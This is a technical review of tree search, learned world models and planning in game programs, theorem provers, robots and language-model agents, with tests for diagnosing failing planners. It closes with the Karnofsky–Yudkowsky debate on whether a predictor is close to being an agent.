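Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and then varied the size of the search. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training computation let a program reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the computation per move. This trade-off held until the search had shrunk to a single position.

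Suppose training a program takes 1,000 units of computation and each move takes 1. Another 9,000 units of training would cut the computation per move to 1/15 of a unit, and after about 9,600 moves the savings would exceed the extra training. A program that will play millions of games should therefore get more training, while a planner that needs to solve a single problem should probably search. Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training, but points out that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

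The exact trade-off found in Hex may not hold in other games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) also found that playing strength improved predictably with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. If the same law applies to Go and chess, AlphaZero could have become stronger in the same training time with a network up to 100 times larger. But a larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, so the program can search fewer positions within a time limit.

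Ruoss and colleagues tried to move all the search into training. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15 billion estimates and took the equivalent of 24 years on one processor. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score, so it approximates Q*.

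It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Memorising positions can't explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that wasn't in the training data. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Leela's newer BT4 network also plays at grandmaster level with its policy alone.

Stockfish's search produced the training data for one network, and AlphaZero-style search produced it for the other. The networks therefore show that a network can store much of what a search finds and apply it to new positions, but not that strong chess is possible without search. The 270-million-parameter network was also weaker than the search it learned from. It was rated 2299 in the tournament, while Stockfish was rated 2711 with 50 milliseconds per move, the same limit used to produce the training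 data.

The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves had a winning chance near 100%, its predictions did not favor the quickest. In one game, a smaller version passed up a checkmate in three moves for one in five. Because the network starts afresh at every move, it could keep switching between winning plans and eventually make a mistake. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by using Stockfish to choose when the network's top five moves all scored above 99%, so the player that reached 2895 relied on search in some positions.

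### When the program has to learn the rules

AlphaZero's tree search uses the rules of the game to find the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero uses a learned model for all three instead. One part of its network turns what the program observes into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and an action and outputs the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A third outputs the policy and value for a hidden state. The search works as before, except that it moves between hidden states instead of board positions.

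MuZero trains its model to predict only the reward, policy and value over the next five steps, not to reproduce the board or the screen. This resembles the value-aware training described earlier, since the model isn't penalized for errors that don't affect these three quantities. The drawback is that MuZero learns from games played using its own search, so its predictions may be poor for plans that this search would rarely explore.

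In Go, MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero, with less computation per position. It trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but with up to 10 seconds, its learned model still let it gain as much from extra time as AlphaZero did with the real rules. Across 57 Atari video games, performance improved only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model is less accurate in Atari. MuZero also did well in these games with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy.

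The original MuZero models each action as having only one possible result. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) extended it to games with chance, such as backgammon, where the extended version matched or beat the best earlier programs.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues tested where MuZero's search helps most by turning off different parts of it on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Go on a small board and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A score of 0% matches the performance of an untrained network, and 100% matches that of the full system.

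| What the agent uses deep search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it looks one step ahead in training) | 47% |
| Computing what the policy should learn | 69% |
| Choosing actions during training | 67% |
| Both of these | 90% |
| Both, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training. Searching in the final test made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed arm. Deep search was often unnecessary in training too, since looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban. *Muesli* (2021) matched MuZero's Atari scores without deep search, although it still learns a model during training.

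Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents a perfect predictor by replacing MuZero's learned model with the real simulator. Running more simulations then improved the median score by only about 2 percentage points. When they also replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy, performance collapsed. In Sokoban, trying all five available actions in the real simulator and picking the one with the highest value gave much worse results than following the policy without search.

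The predictor was exact in that test, so the likely cause is the value function, which was trained mainly on states that the policy visits. A search that leaves those states tends to pick ones whose value is overestimated, as in Chang and colleagues' robot experiments. MuZero's usual search mostly avoids this problem because the policy keeps the search close to the states used in training.

On unfamiliar tasks, the problem appeared even with the usual search. Agents trained on a few mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man did somewhat better in new mazes when they searched with the real simulator. But they still did much worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes, and very large searches hurt their performance. The decline began after 125 simulations with the learned model and appeared at 3,125 with the real simulator.

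An agent can also learn how to search. In *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023), an agent takes 19 imaginary steps in a learned model before each real one. It learns from the real rewards which imaginary actions to try and when to return to the starting point. It solved 94.5% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the model. The comparison doesn't hold computation fixed, since the agent with the model does many more steps of calculation per move.

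### Too many moves to list

A tree search normally lists every action in each position. This is impossible for a humanoid robot with 21 joints, which would have about ten billion possible actions even if each joint had only three settings. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a small number of actions from the policy at each position and searches only among those.

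Sampled MuZero corrects the selection formula for this by setting P to each action's share of the sample. The policy has already influenced which actions are in the sample, so using its probabilities as P would count its influence twice.

On a full-size Go board, which has 362 possible moves, a program that sampled 50 moves at each position played nearly as well as one that considered all 362, though Hubert and colleagues ran each setting only once. The same sampling method also learned to control simulated humanoids with up to 56 controls, and it could learn some tasks with many controls from as few as five sampled actions per decision.

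These results depend on the policy giving good actions a reasonable probability. By the coverage formula, 50 draws include a move with a 1% probability only about 40% of the time. During training, the program may sample such a move in a later game and learn to favour it, but on any given turn it can choose only from the moves it has sampled.

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka et al., 2022) shows that a search can do worse than the policy guiding it. Suppose the policy gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only the third wins. Sampling a move from the policy wins 20% of the time, but a search that only has time to check the two most probable moves never wins.

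Their method, Gumbel MuZero, randomly draws the moves to check, without repeats. The winning move is then one of the two drawn about 49% of the time, compared with 36% if the draws could repeat. To draw them, the program adds a random number to the logarithm of each move's probability and keeps the moves with the highest totals. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, so the move with the highest total is an ordinary draw from the policy. The program then increases each total by an amount that grows with the move's measured value, and chooses the move with the highest result. It therefore abandons the ordinary draw only for a move with a higher measured value, so on average it does at least as well as the policy if the measured values are correct.

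When the program has more simulations, it divides them into rounds. With 200 simulations and 16 moves, it uses about 50 on the 16 moves, drops the worse half, uses another 50 on the remaining eight, and continues until one is left. Gumbel MuZero also changes what the policy learns about moves the search didn't try. It assigns them the position's estimated average value, so training no longer treats an untried move as a bad one. Danihelka and colleagues found that the method matched the best existing results on Go, chess and Atari and did much better than MuZero when there were few simulations.

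### Tree search for proofs

Formal mathematics resembles a board game in the ways that matter for AlphaZero. The position is the list of statements still to prove, and a move is a tactic, a short instruction that transforms one of them. The proof checker Lean computes exactly what is left to prove after each tactic and detects when the proof is complete.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses this similarity. Its network proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps a proof needs, and a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's decides which tactics to explore. Because there are endless possible tactics, the search samples them from the network, as Sampled MuZero does. When a tactic splits a statement into several parts that must all be proved, the search judges the split by its hardest part, a rule that board games don't need.

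AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal statements, most of which a language model had translated from ordinary mathematical text. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together, the two programs scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days. For difficult problems, AlphaProof also generated many variations and trained on them before trying again, which improved its policy and value for that problem.

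### Tree search for reasoning in words

When a language model writes an answer, predicting the next state is trivial, because it is the text so far plus the next token (a word or part of a word). It is harder to choose that token and to judge an unfinished answer. There are around 100,000 possible tokens at each step, compared with about 30 legal moves in chess, and an answer can be thousands of tokens long.

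DeepSeek tried an AlphaZero-style method while developing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. According to its paper on the model, the researchers had the model divide its answers into steps, used a value model to guide a search over the steps, and trained both models on the results. The space of possible texts was so large that they had to limit how far the search could expand each point in the tree, which left it stuck on mediocre answers. They also found it hard to train a value model that judged partial answers well, and a poor one misdirected every step. They concluded that search could improve answers when a good value model already existed, but they couldn't reproduce the repeated improvement that AlphaZero gets from training on its own searches.

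DeepSeek instead generated complete answers, checked the final results and rewarded the correct ones. With this training, the share of problems that a version of the model solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on a set from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The paper gives no measurements from the tree-search attempt, so it is weak evidence against other ways of using tree search.

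In the same month, *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported a success with smaller models. Its model writes each step of a solution together with computer code, and the search discards steps whose code doesn't run. The program compares many complete solutions to estimate which steps tend to lead to correct answers, then uses these comparisons to train a model that scores steps. The method is close to what DeepSeek had attempted, but has the advantages of larger steps and an automatic check on each one. After four rounds of search and training, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 58.8% to 90.0% on MATH, the competition problems from earlier sections. The 90.0% includes the benefit of a search for each answer, so the increase doesn't measure the improvement in the model alone.

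Models can also do very well without tree search. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes a model from Moonshot that used no tree search, value function or model for scoring individual steps, yet performed about as well as the leading reasoning models of the time. Even with an exact checker, tree search doesn't always give the best results. Kimina-Prover, a 2025 system that writes whole Lean proofs, solved 80.7% of miniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, with 8,192 attempts at each. The best published result from a tree-search system had been about 73%, though the two systems used different models and amounts of computation.

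At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Harmonic's Aristotle system solved five of the six problems in Lean, using a search descended from AlphaZero's. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved the same five in ordinary prose, without a proof checker.

Even without a tree, a reasoning model can do a good deal of search within a single long answer by trying an approach, detecting that it fails and going back to an earlier point. Like the chess networks, it has learned which lines to try and when to abandon them. But it can also use the text of its failed attempts when choosing the next one, whereas AlphaZero's search passes only visit counts and average values back up the tree.

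## Find out which part of a failing planner is at fault

When a plan fails, the planner's own records usually don't show why. People often respond by searching longer or training a better predictor, but either can be wasted effort if the fault lies elsewhere. Four tests help find the fault, listed here in the order a tester would normally run them. They need a simulator or another environment that the tester can reset.

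| Test | Informative result | Likely fault | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the predictor with the real environment | Success barely rises | The search or the scoring rule | Whether the predictor is good enough for a better search |
| Execute the rejected candidates | Some of them work | The score | Whether the predictor or the scoring rule misled it |
| Score a known solution | It beats every candidate the planner tried | The search | Whether a larger search would find it |
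| Compare scores on predicted and real outcomes | Real outcomes give a good ranking, predicted ones a poor one | The predictor | Whether the search would find good plans if predictions improved |

### Replace the predictor with the real environment

Gao and colleagues ran this test on two simulated tasks, moving between two rooms and pushing a cube to a target. For each candidate, the planner used the simulator's true dynamics instead of a learned model's prediction. The scoring rule and search budget stayed the same. Each success rate is based on 600 attempts.

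| Task | Learned predictor | Exact dynamics | Failures with exact dynamics in which no logged search held a good candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 87.7% | 85.5% | 86 of 87 |
| Cube | 66.2% | 76.8% | 127 of 139 |

Giving the planner exact dynamics removed about a third of the failures on Cube. It removed none on Two-Room, where the small drop in performance could easily be chance. Most of the failures therefore had a cause other than inaccurate dynamics. Gao and colleagues attribute them to the search, as their bound on blind search suggests.

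The logs alone don't quite prove that the sampler is at fault. When a logged search held any good candidates, about 93% to 95% of its candidates were good. This suggests the logs come from late in the search, after CEM had narrowed its samples. An earlier round might have included a good plan that the score ranked too low to keep. The logs would also look the same if no plan of the allowed length could reach the goal.

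A second experiment supports Gao and colleagues' diagnosis. They kept the learned predictor, the scoring rule and the budget, but started the search from a recorded demonstration with a similar start and goal. Success on Cube rose from 66.2% to 88.3%, above the 76.8% that the planner achieved with exact dynamics from the ordinary starting point. Success on Two-Room rose from 87.7% to 98.2%.

On Reacher, a task with a jointed arm, the same change lowered success from 83.2% to 64.8%. A separate network, trained to recognise promising actions, had rated the retrieved sequences for Reacher little or no better than the best 5% of random ones. The full system compares these ratings before planning and turns retrieval off when the retrieved sequences' advantage is too small. It also includes the ratings in the score, and reached 94.7% success on Cube and 99.2% on Two-Room.

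### Execute the rejected candidates

Jia and colleagues tested a planner on 64 versions of Push-T, the block-pushing task. Its predictor, DINO-WM, predicts numerical summaries of camera images. From each search, the researchers saved 900 of the 9,000 candidate plans, taken from the first, middle and last rounds, and ran all 900 in the simulator.

The planner failed on 20 tasks, and a saved candidate worked in only three of them, so perfect selection from the saved candidates would have raised the number of successes from 44 to 47. The 8,100 unsaved candidates might have included a few more successes, but the saved candidates include the first round, so they at least cover good plans that the search tried early and then dropped.

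Selection can matter more in other settings. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found that scoring often failed to select a candidate that would have worked. After a wide search, though, the choice among the remaining candidates made little difference, perhaps because they were nearly alike.

For language agents, the same test compares the share of tasks solved by at least one attempt with the share solved by the selected attempt. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports both shares for coding, robotics and medical tasks. In the earlier software-repair experiment, the shares were 79.0% and 76.4%.

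If none of the candidates work, better selection at the end can't help. But the score may still be at fault, because CEM also uses it to decide where to sample next, and a misleading score can keep it from trying good plans.

### Score a known solution

To check for this, the tester takes a plan that works, such as an expert's recorded actions, and has the planner predict its outcome and score it like any other candidate. Machine-translation researchers similarly score a reference translation with the model.

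Jia and colleagues' planner ranks plans by cost, the distance between the predicted final image and the goal image, so lower is better. They call a failure a search failure if

cost(known solution) < lowest cost among the candidates tried,

and a scoring failure otherwise. In one Push-T failure, the known solution had a cost of 0.091 and the best saved candidate 0.33. The planner would have chosen the solution if it had tried it.

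| Task | Predictor | Failures | Failures in which the score preferred the known solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, development tasks | DINO-WM | 20 | 17 |
| Push-T, official test | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| Push-T, official test | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall (crossing through a door) | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld (robot-arm tasks) | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |

The two tests agreed on every failure among the Push-T development tasks. The three scoring failures were also the three in which a rejected candidate had worked.

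Even after a search failure, a larger search might not find the missed plan. A scoring failure means that this particular solution scored too low, and the planner may also have missed a different one that it would have ranked first. In practice, the label rarely depended on the choice of solution. When Jia and colleagues used other successful plans for comparison, it changed in none of the 20 Push-T failures and in one of 50 on Metaworld.

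The known solution also has to fit within the planner's horizon. In Metaworld's official tests, the goal is 100 steps away, but a plan covers only 30. The first 30 steps of an expert's solution may end in an image that looks unlike the goal, so they can score badly even if the predictor is perfect. Jia and colleagues therefore built shorter tasks from 30-step pieces of expert runs. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) also replaced the predictor with the real simulator on sixteen Metaworld tasks, and concludes that a model can guide planning only when the target lies close to the end of the imagined trajectory.

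### Compare scores on predicted and real outcomes

On Metaworld, the known solution never scored best. To find out why, Jia and colleagues ran the planner's chosen plans and scored the real final images with the same distance rule.

They measured the quality of each ranking by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a better score than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and a random one has 0.5. The score's AUROC was 0.94 on real outcomes but 0.54 on predicted ones. When they compared successes and failures on the same task, the score ranked 98% of the pairs correctly using real outcomes and 25% using predictions, which is worse than chance.

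The scoring rule therefore worked, and the predictions were at fault. A known solution ends at the goal image, so its real cost is zero, but its predicted cost was 0.58. The planner preferred plans with a predicted cost of 0.32, and when those plans failed, their real cost was typically 2.3 times the predicted cost.

The same test can also rule out the predictor as the cause of the failure. In Singh's two-room experiment, the predictions were fairly accurate, but the distance rule ranked even real positions badly.

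Jia and colleagues found the Metaworld pattern again in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, with two predictors trained on real robots. The AUROC was 0.89 and 0.97 on real outcomes, but 0.55 and 0.38 on predicted ones. But these tasks were easy, since a robot that stood still solved 69 of 90.

When running many plans is impractical, a tester can first check whether the model's summaries reveal which action was taken. *ATM* (2026) tries to recover the action from the summaries before and after a real step. Across three tasks, the accuracy of this recovery tracked planning success much better than prediction error did. *ATM* also tests whether a method of recovering actions from the model's predicted steps works on real steps. If it doesn't, actions may have consistent effects in the model's predictions that differ from their real effects.

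### Test the plans that the planner really produces

A score can rank one set of plans well and another no better than chance. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with H-JEPA, a planner that steers a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. H-JEPA adjusts its plans by gradient descent for up to 90 steps to reduce the predicted distance to the goal.

Liu and colleagues stopped the optimisation at different points and ran the resulting plans from 720 saved situations.

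| Optimisation steps | Real error at the end of the plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 23.0 |
| 30 | 22.8 |
| 90 | 23.4 |

The predicted error kept falling throughout, but the real error stopped falling after the first 10 to 30 steps. The gap between them grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

To see how this happens, let ε be the amount by which the predictor underestimates a plan's cost, so that predicted cost = real cost − ε. The direction in which gradient descent moves the plan is then

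−∇(predicted cost) = −∇(real cost) + ∇ε.

The first term improves the plan, and the second raises its predicted score without improving it. Once the easy improvements are gone, most of the further increase in predicted score can come from the second term. An error that is the same for every plan does no harm here either, because its gradient is zero. But an error that is small for every plan can still change quickly as the plan changes, and this can pull the optimisation in the wrong direction.

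In a second test, the same predictor ranked eight plans from each of three sources in 300 situations. Picking at random would find the best of the eight 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the eight plans | Predictor picked the best one | Real error of the plan it picked | Average underestimate of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA's optimised plans | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded runs from similar situations | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
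| A generator trained to propose plans for the current goal | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The optimised plans may also have differed less in real quality, which would make them harder to rank. But the predictor's large underestimates for these plans fit the explanation that the optimisation had exploited its errors. Good ranking isn't enough on its own. The predictor ranked the recorded runs most accurately, but they were poor plans for the current goal, so the one it picked still had the largest error.

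Liu and colleagues built a planner on this result. The generator proposes plans, five steps of optimisation improve them without moving them far from the originals, and the predictor then picks one. The planner reached the goal in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 67.6% for H-JEPA, and used 26 times less computation. Its success rate was 78.7% without optimisation, and 44.7% when it followed a single proposal without ranking.

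They also tried an easier diagnostic, rerunning the planner with different random numbers. Three runs of H-JEPA solved 72% of 50 mazes on average, but 92% of the mazes were solved in at least one run. The predictor was therefore good enough for the planner to solve most of the mazes that any one run failed. Starting each low-level search from five times as many random plans didn't help. Three more runs with that change solved 70% on average.

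### Match the remedy to the fault

If the search is at fault, more search should help. When Jia and colleagues quadrupled CEM's population on Push-T, successes rose from 62 to 70 of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. Using the score to choose from the planner's final candidates and 100 retrieved demonstrations worked better, with 78 successes for DINO-WM and 82 for JEPA-WM. This repaired 30 search failures and none of the 10 scoring failures.

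On Metaworld, where scoring was at fault, the larger search found plans with better predicted scores on 108 of 112 tasks, but the number of successes with DINO-WM fell from 45 to 43. With JEPA-WM it rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance. These results agree with the earlier regret bound, in which the harm from prediction errors grows with the size of the errors and the number of candidates.

When predictions are this unreliable, the planner can do better by not using them. Jia and colleagues retrieved the 30 demonstrations whose starts and ends best matched the task, averaged their actions and carried out the result. Suppose each demonstration misses by a shared offset b plus its own random error with variance s². In one dimension, the expected squared miss is

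b² + s² for a single demonstration, and b² + s²/K for the average of K.

With an offset of 1 cm and random errors of 5 cm, a single demonstration typically misses by about 5 cm, and the average of 30 demonstrations typically misses by about 1.4 cm.

The table compares this with starting CEM from the retrieved demonstrations, using DINO-WM.

| Task | Usual fault | CEM started from demonstrations | Average of demonstrations, no predictor |
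|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Search | 80 of 96 | 44 of 96 |
| Wall | Search | 59 of 64 | 3 of 64 |
| Metaworld, new tasks | Scoring | 100 of 168 | 127 of 168 |
| RoboCasa | Scoring | 77 of 90 | 88 of 90 |

Averaging demonstrations fails on Wall because they go through the door at different times, so their average can run into the wall. On Metaworld, its success depends heavily on retrieving demonstrations that end with the hand in the right place. Without information about where the hand should end up, it solved only 13 of the 168 tasks. Most of its lead over CEM also came from placing the hand, not from moving the object.

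Starting the search from demonstrations also helped on Metaworld, raising successes from 45 to 88 on the 112 tasks used for the diagnosis, even though all the failures had been scoring failures. Starting near a demonstration keeps the search among plans where the predictor is accurate. An improvement from a better starting point, like Gao and colleagues' result on Cube, is therefore weaker evidence of a search failure than it seems.

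Even when more search is the right remedy, it matters whether the planner searches once or replans during the episode. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* compared one large search with several smaller ones spread over an episode. On Push-T, with the same total number of candidates, planning once succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes and replanning in 52. In PointMaze, replanning with 1,920 candidates per episode succeeded 89.6% of the time, compared with 77.1% for a single search with 9,000.

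### A worse predictor changes the diagnosis

The part at fault can change even when the task doesn't. Jia and colleagues kept the Push-T task and the planner the same but stored the predictor's numbers with fewer and fewer bits, which made its predictions less accurate.

| Precision | DINO-WM: share of failures due to scoring | DINO-WM: successes of 96 | JEPA-WM: share of failures due to scoring | JEPA-WM: successes of 96 |
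|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22% | 86 | 33% | 85 |
| 6 bits | 80% | 57 | 0% | 85 |
| 5 bits | 90% | 44 | 38% | 86 |
| 4 bits | 91% | 6 | 73% | 67 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 0 | 100% | 1 |

The successes are for CEM started from demonstrations. Averaging the demonstrations doesn't use the predictor, so it solved 53 of the 96 tasks regardless of precision. It became a better choice than CEM at 5 bits for DINO-WM and at 3 bits for JEPA-WM.

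Choosing a method takes more than knowing the most common type of failure. With DINO-WM at 6 bits, 80% of ordinary CEM's failures were scoring failures, but CEM started from demonstrations still did slightly better than averaging. Jia and colleagues' rule therefore also uses how often CEM fails and how often averaging works. Over all ten rows and models, following the rule solved 678 of 960 tasks, while always averaging solved 530 and always using CEM solved 517. Comparing the two methods' success rates on the development tasks would have led to the same choices, so here the diagnosis mainly helped explain why one method worked better.

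A harder goal can have a similar effect. When Jia and colleagues doubled the distance to the goal on Push-T, half of DINO-WM's failures became scoring failures.

### Agents that don't make use of a predictor

A language-model agent can fail in a third way, by misusing the predictor. The agent decides whether to consult the predictor, what to ask and what to do with the answer, and it can get any of these wrong even if the predictor is perfect.

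*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models that read text and images. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake on a grid, navigating a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. In each, the agent could try an action in an exact copy of the environment before acting for real.

| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Tasks in which the agent used it |
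|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average, and only slightly. GPT-5 rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% on Sokoban, but got slightly worse at navigation. The reported percentages imply 64 games each of the frozen lake and Sokoban, so chance may account for part of those gains.

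When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting, average performance fell on every task. Agents that called the simulator many times also tended to fail, though this may be partly because they called it more on hard tasks. Many got stuck in loops or kept replanning without making progress. Others simulated a single guess to confirm it instead of comparing several options.

A short program could have used the same simulator much better. On a 16-square grid where moves always work as intended, it could find the shortest safe route by trying all four moves from every square, which takes 64 predictions.

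In the experiment's published procedure, simulated and real actions count toward the same limit on turns, so an agent that simulated a lot had fewer turns left to act. Some of the harm may come from that limit rather than from poor judgement.

The tested models were also old as of late 2026. No published study seems to have given GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5 the same optional simulator, so the results may not hold for current agents.

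### Let a program run the simulations

Language models benefit more consistently when an outside program decides what to simulate and how to use the result. *SIMURA* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a web-browsing agent built this way on GPT-4o. At each step, the language model proposes up to 20 actions, and the program groups similar ones. The model then predicts the page each distinct action would lead to and rates how much progress that page would represent. The program takes the highest-rated action.

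| Task | First proposed action | Simulate and choose |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flights online (90 questions) | 14.4% | 32.2% |
| Questions that need several websites (100) | 20.2% | 29.8% |
| General web tasks (100) | 19% | 23% |

The first two gains are statistically significant, but the third could easily be due to chance. On the flight questions, the share of runs that ended because the agent kept repeating an action fell from 44% to 19%. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of prediction, because the second method also considers more actions and uses much more computation. On the multi-website questions, the simulating agent got worse with newer versions of GPT-4o, so its success depended partly on how a particular model responded to its prompts.

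*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a similar result in games. One system translated each game's rules into Python code, ran a tree search on the code, and matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on most of the games tested.

Supplying predictions automatically can also help, if they are accurate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, gave an agent built on Gemma 4 a prediction to read before it chose each action. The agent matched a reference agent's choices more often with perfect predictions than with none, and less often with noisy ones. Their system therefore hides a prediction when the model that produced it assigned its words a low average probability.

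More recent models have also done well at choosing between simulated plans. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulate whole attempts at office and customer-service tasks, then selected one. The simulator could look up real records but couldn't change them. On retail customer service, success rose with the number of simulated attempts.

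| Model and simulator | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with lookups | 49% | 72% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4, single prompt | 5% | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with lookups | 67% | 79% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, single prompt | 10% | 13% | 19% |

In the single-prompt version, the model had to predict each result using only the information in the prompt. The prompt often leaves out a record the model needs, because finding that record may require reading another one that points to it. If the answer is three lookups away and each record points to one of ten others, a simulator that follows the chain needs four reads, while one that must choose all its reads in advance may need most of a thousand. These results compare simulators with each other, so they don't show how well the agents would have done without simulation.

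### How accurate a judge must be

A search program also needs a judge to score the options. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate that judge has to be. CodeLlama-13B, an early open model, wrote database queries and short programs for school maths problems. Chen and colleagues controlled the judge's accuracy by starting with a score based on each answer's true quality and reversing it at random some of the time.

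"When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning? It Depends on the Discriminator" compared tree search with re-ranking, which generates complete answers and picks the one that a judge scores highest. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the judge was at most 80% accurate and did better from around 90%. On database queries, every search method needed a judge that was about 80% accurate to beat the model's single most likely answer. Repeatedly revising an answer usually beat re-ranking only when the judge was perfect. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods.

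Tree search probably needs a better judge because it scores an unfinished answer by completing it several times and keeping the highest score, so one mistake by the judge can make a bad step look good. If all five completions of a step are wrong, a judge that reverses 20% of scores gives at least one of them a high score 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). A judge that reverses 10% does so 41% of the time.

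Given one correct and one incorrect query, GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge of real answers at the time, picked the correct one about 76% of the time. On the maths problems, its accuracy was 94%. Showing judges the result of running a program raised their accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on queries and 8 on maths.

The 90% threshold applies to one weak generator and a judge whose mistakes are random, so tests of judges on other tasks give only a rough idea of whether tree search is worthwhile. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a language-model judge agreed with people in 95 of 120 cases (79%) about whether an agent had completed a computer task. A program that read the application's exact state agreed with them in 113 (94%). Many of the judge's difficulties came from details that barely show on a screen, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of separate cells.

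## Judge how close a given predictor is to being an agent

The last section described a short program that more than doubled a language model's success at finding flights by proposing actions, predicting their results and picking one. Results like that suggest that a small program can turn any good predictor into an agent, a system that chooses and carries out its own actions. Writers on AI safety have argued about this for more than a decade, because a powerful predictor that never became an agent might be useful without being dangerous.

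### Computing the best action without taking it

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for distinguishing predictors from agents. He was explaining why GiveWell didn't recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with AI far more intelligent than people. One of his objections was that the institute simply assumed such an AI would be an agent. Google Maps, by contrast, compares routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one, which the driver can follow or ignore.

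Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as two programs that share a first step, which is to calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool shows the user A, its likely effects and other actions that scored well. In most software a programmer can choose either second step, and Karnofsky expected the same of very intelligent software. The tool is not instructed to bring about a high P, so it has no reason to deceive the user about A.

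Karnofsky also anticipated the objection that a tool may need more data to score its options, and that collecting data is an action. He answered that the tool can take its existing data as fixed and recommend what people should collect. Others had argued that people racing for power would build agents anyway. Karnofsky replied that such people would probably ignore safety theory too, so security measures would be needed to stop them.

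Karnofsky's tool is already a planner, except that a person carries out the plan. Its first step includes the generator, predictor, score and selector, so it does much more than predict outcomes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, focused on that first step in a reply the same year. Karnofsky had sketched the tool as a loop that predicts the outcome of every possible action and reports the action with the highest utility. Yudkowsky pointed out that no program can try every action in a hard problem, and gave Rubik's Cube as an example. Predicting what a turn does is trivial, but with 18 possible turns at each step, there are about 10^25 sequences of 20 turns. According to Yudkowsky, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need 20 turns, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer.

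Yudkowsky identified four unexplained parts in the proposal: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding good actions without trying them all, and explaining the result. An outcome predictor only predicts consequences. Explaining the result is hard because, for example, a chess program's full reason for a move may be a tree of billions of positions.

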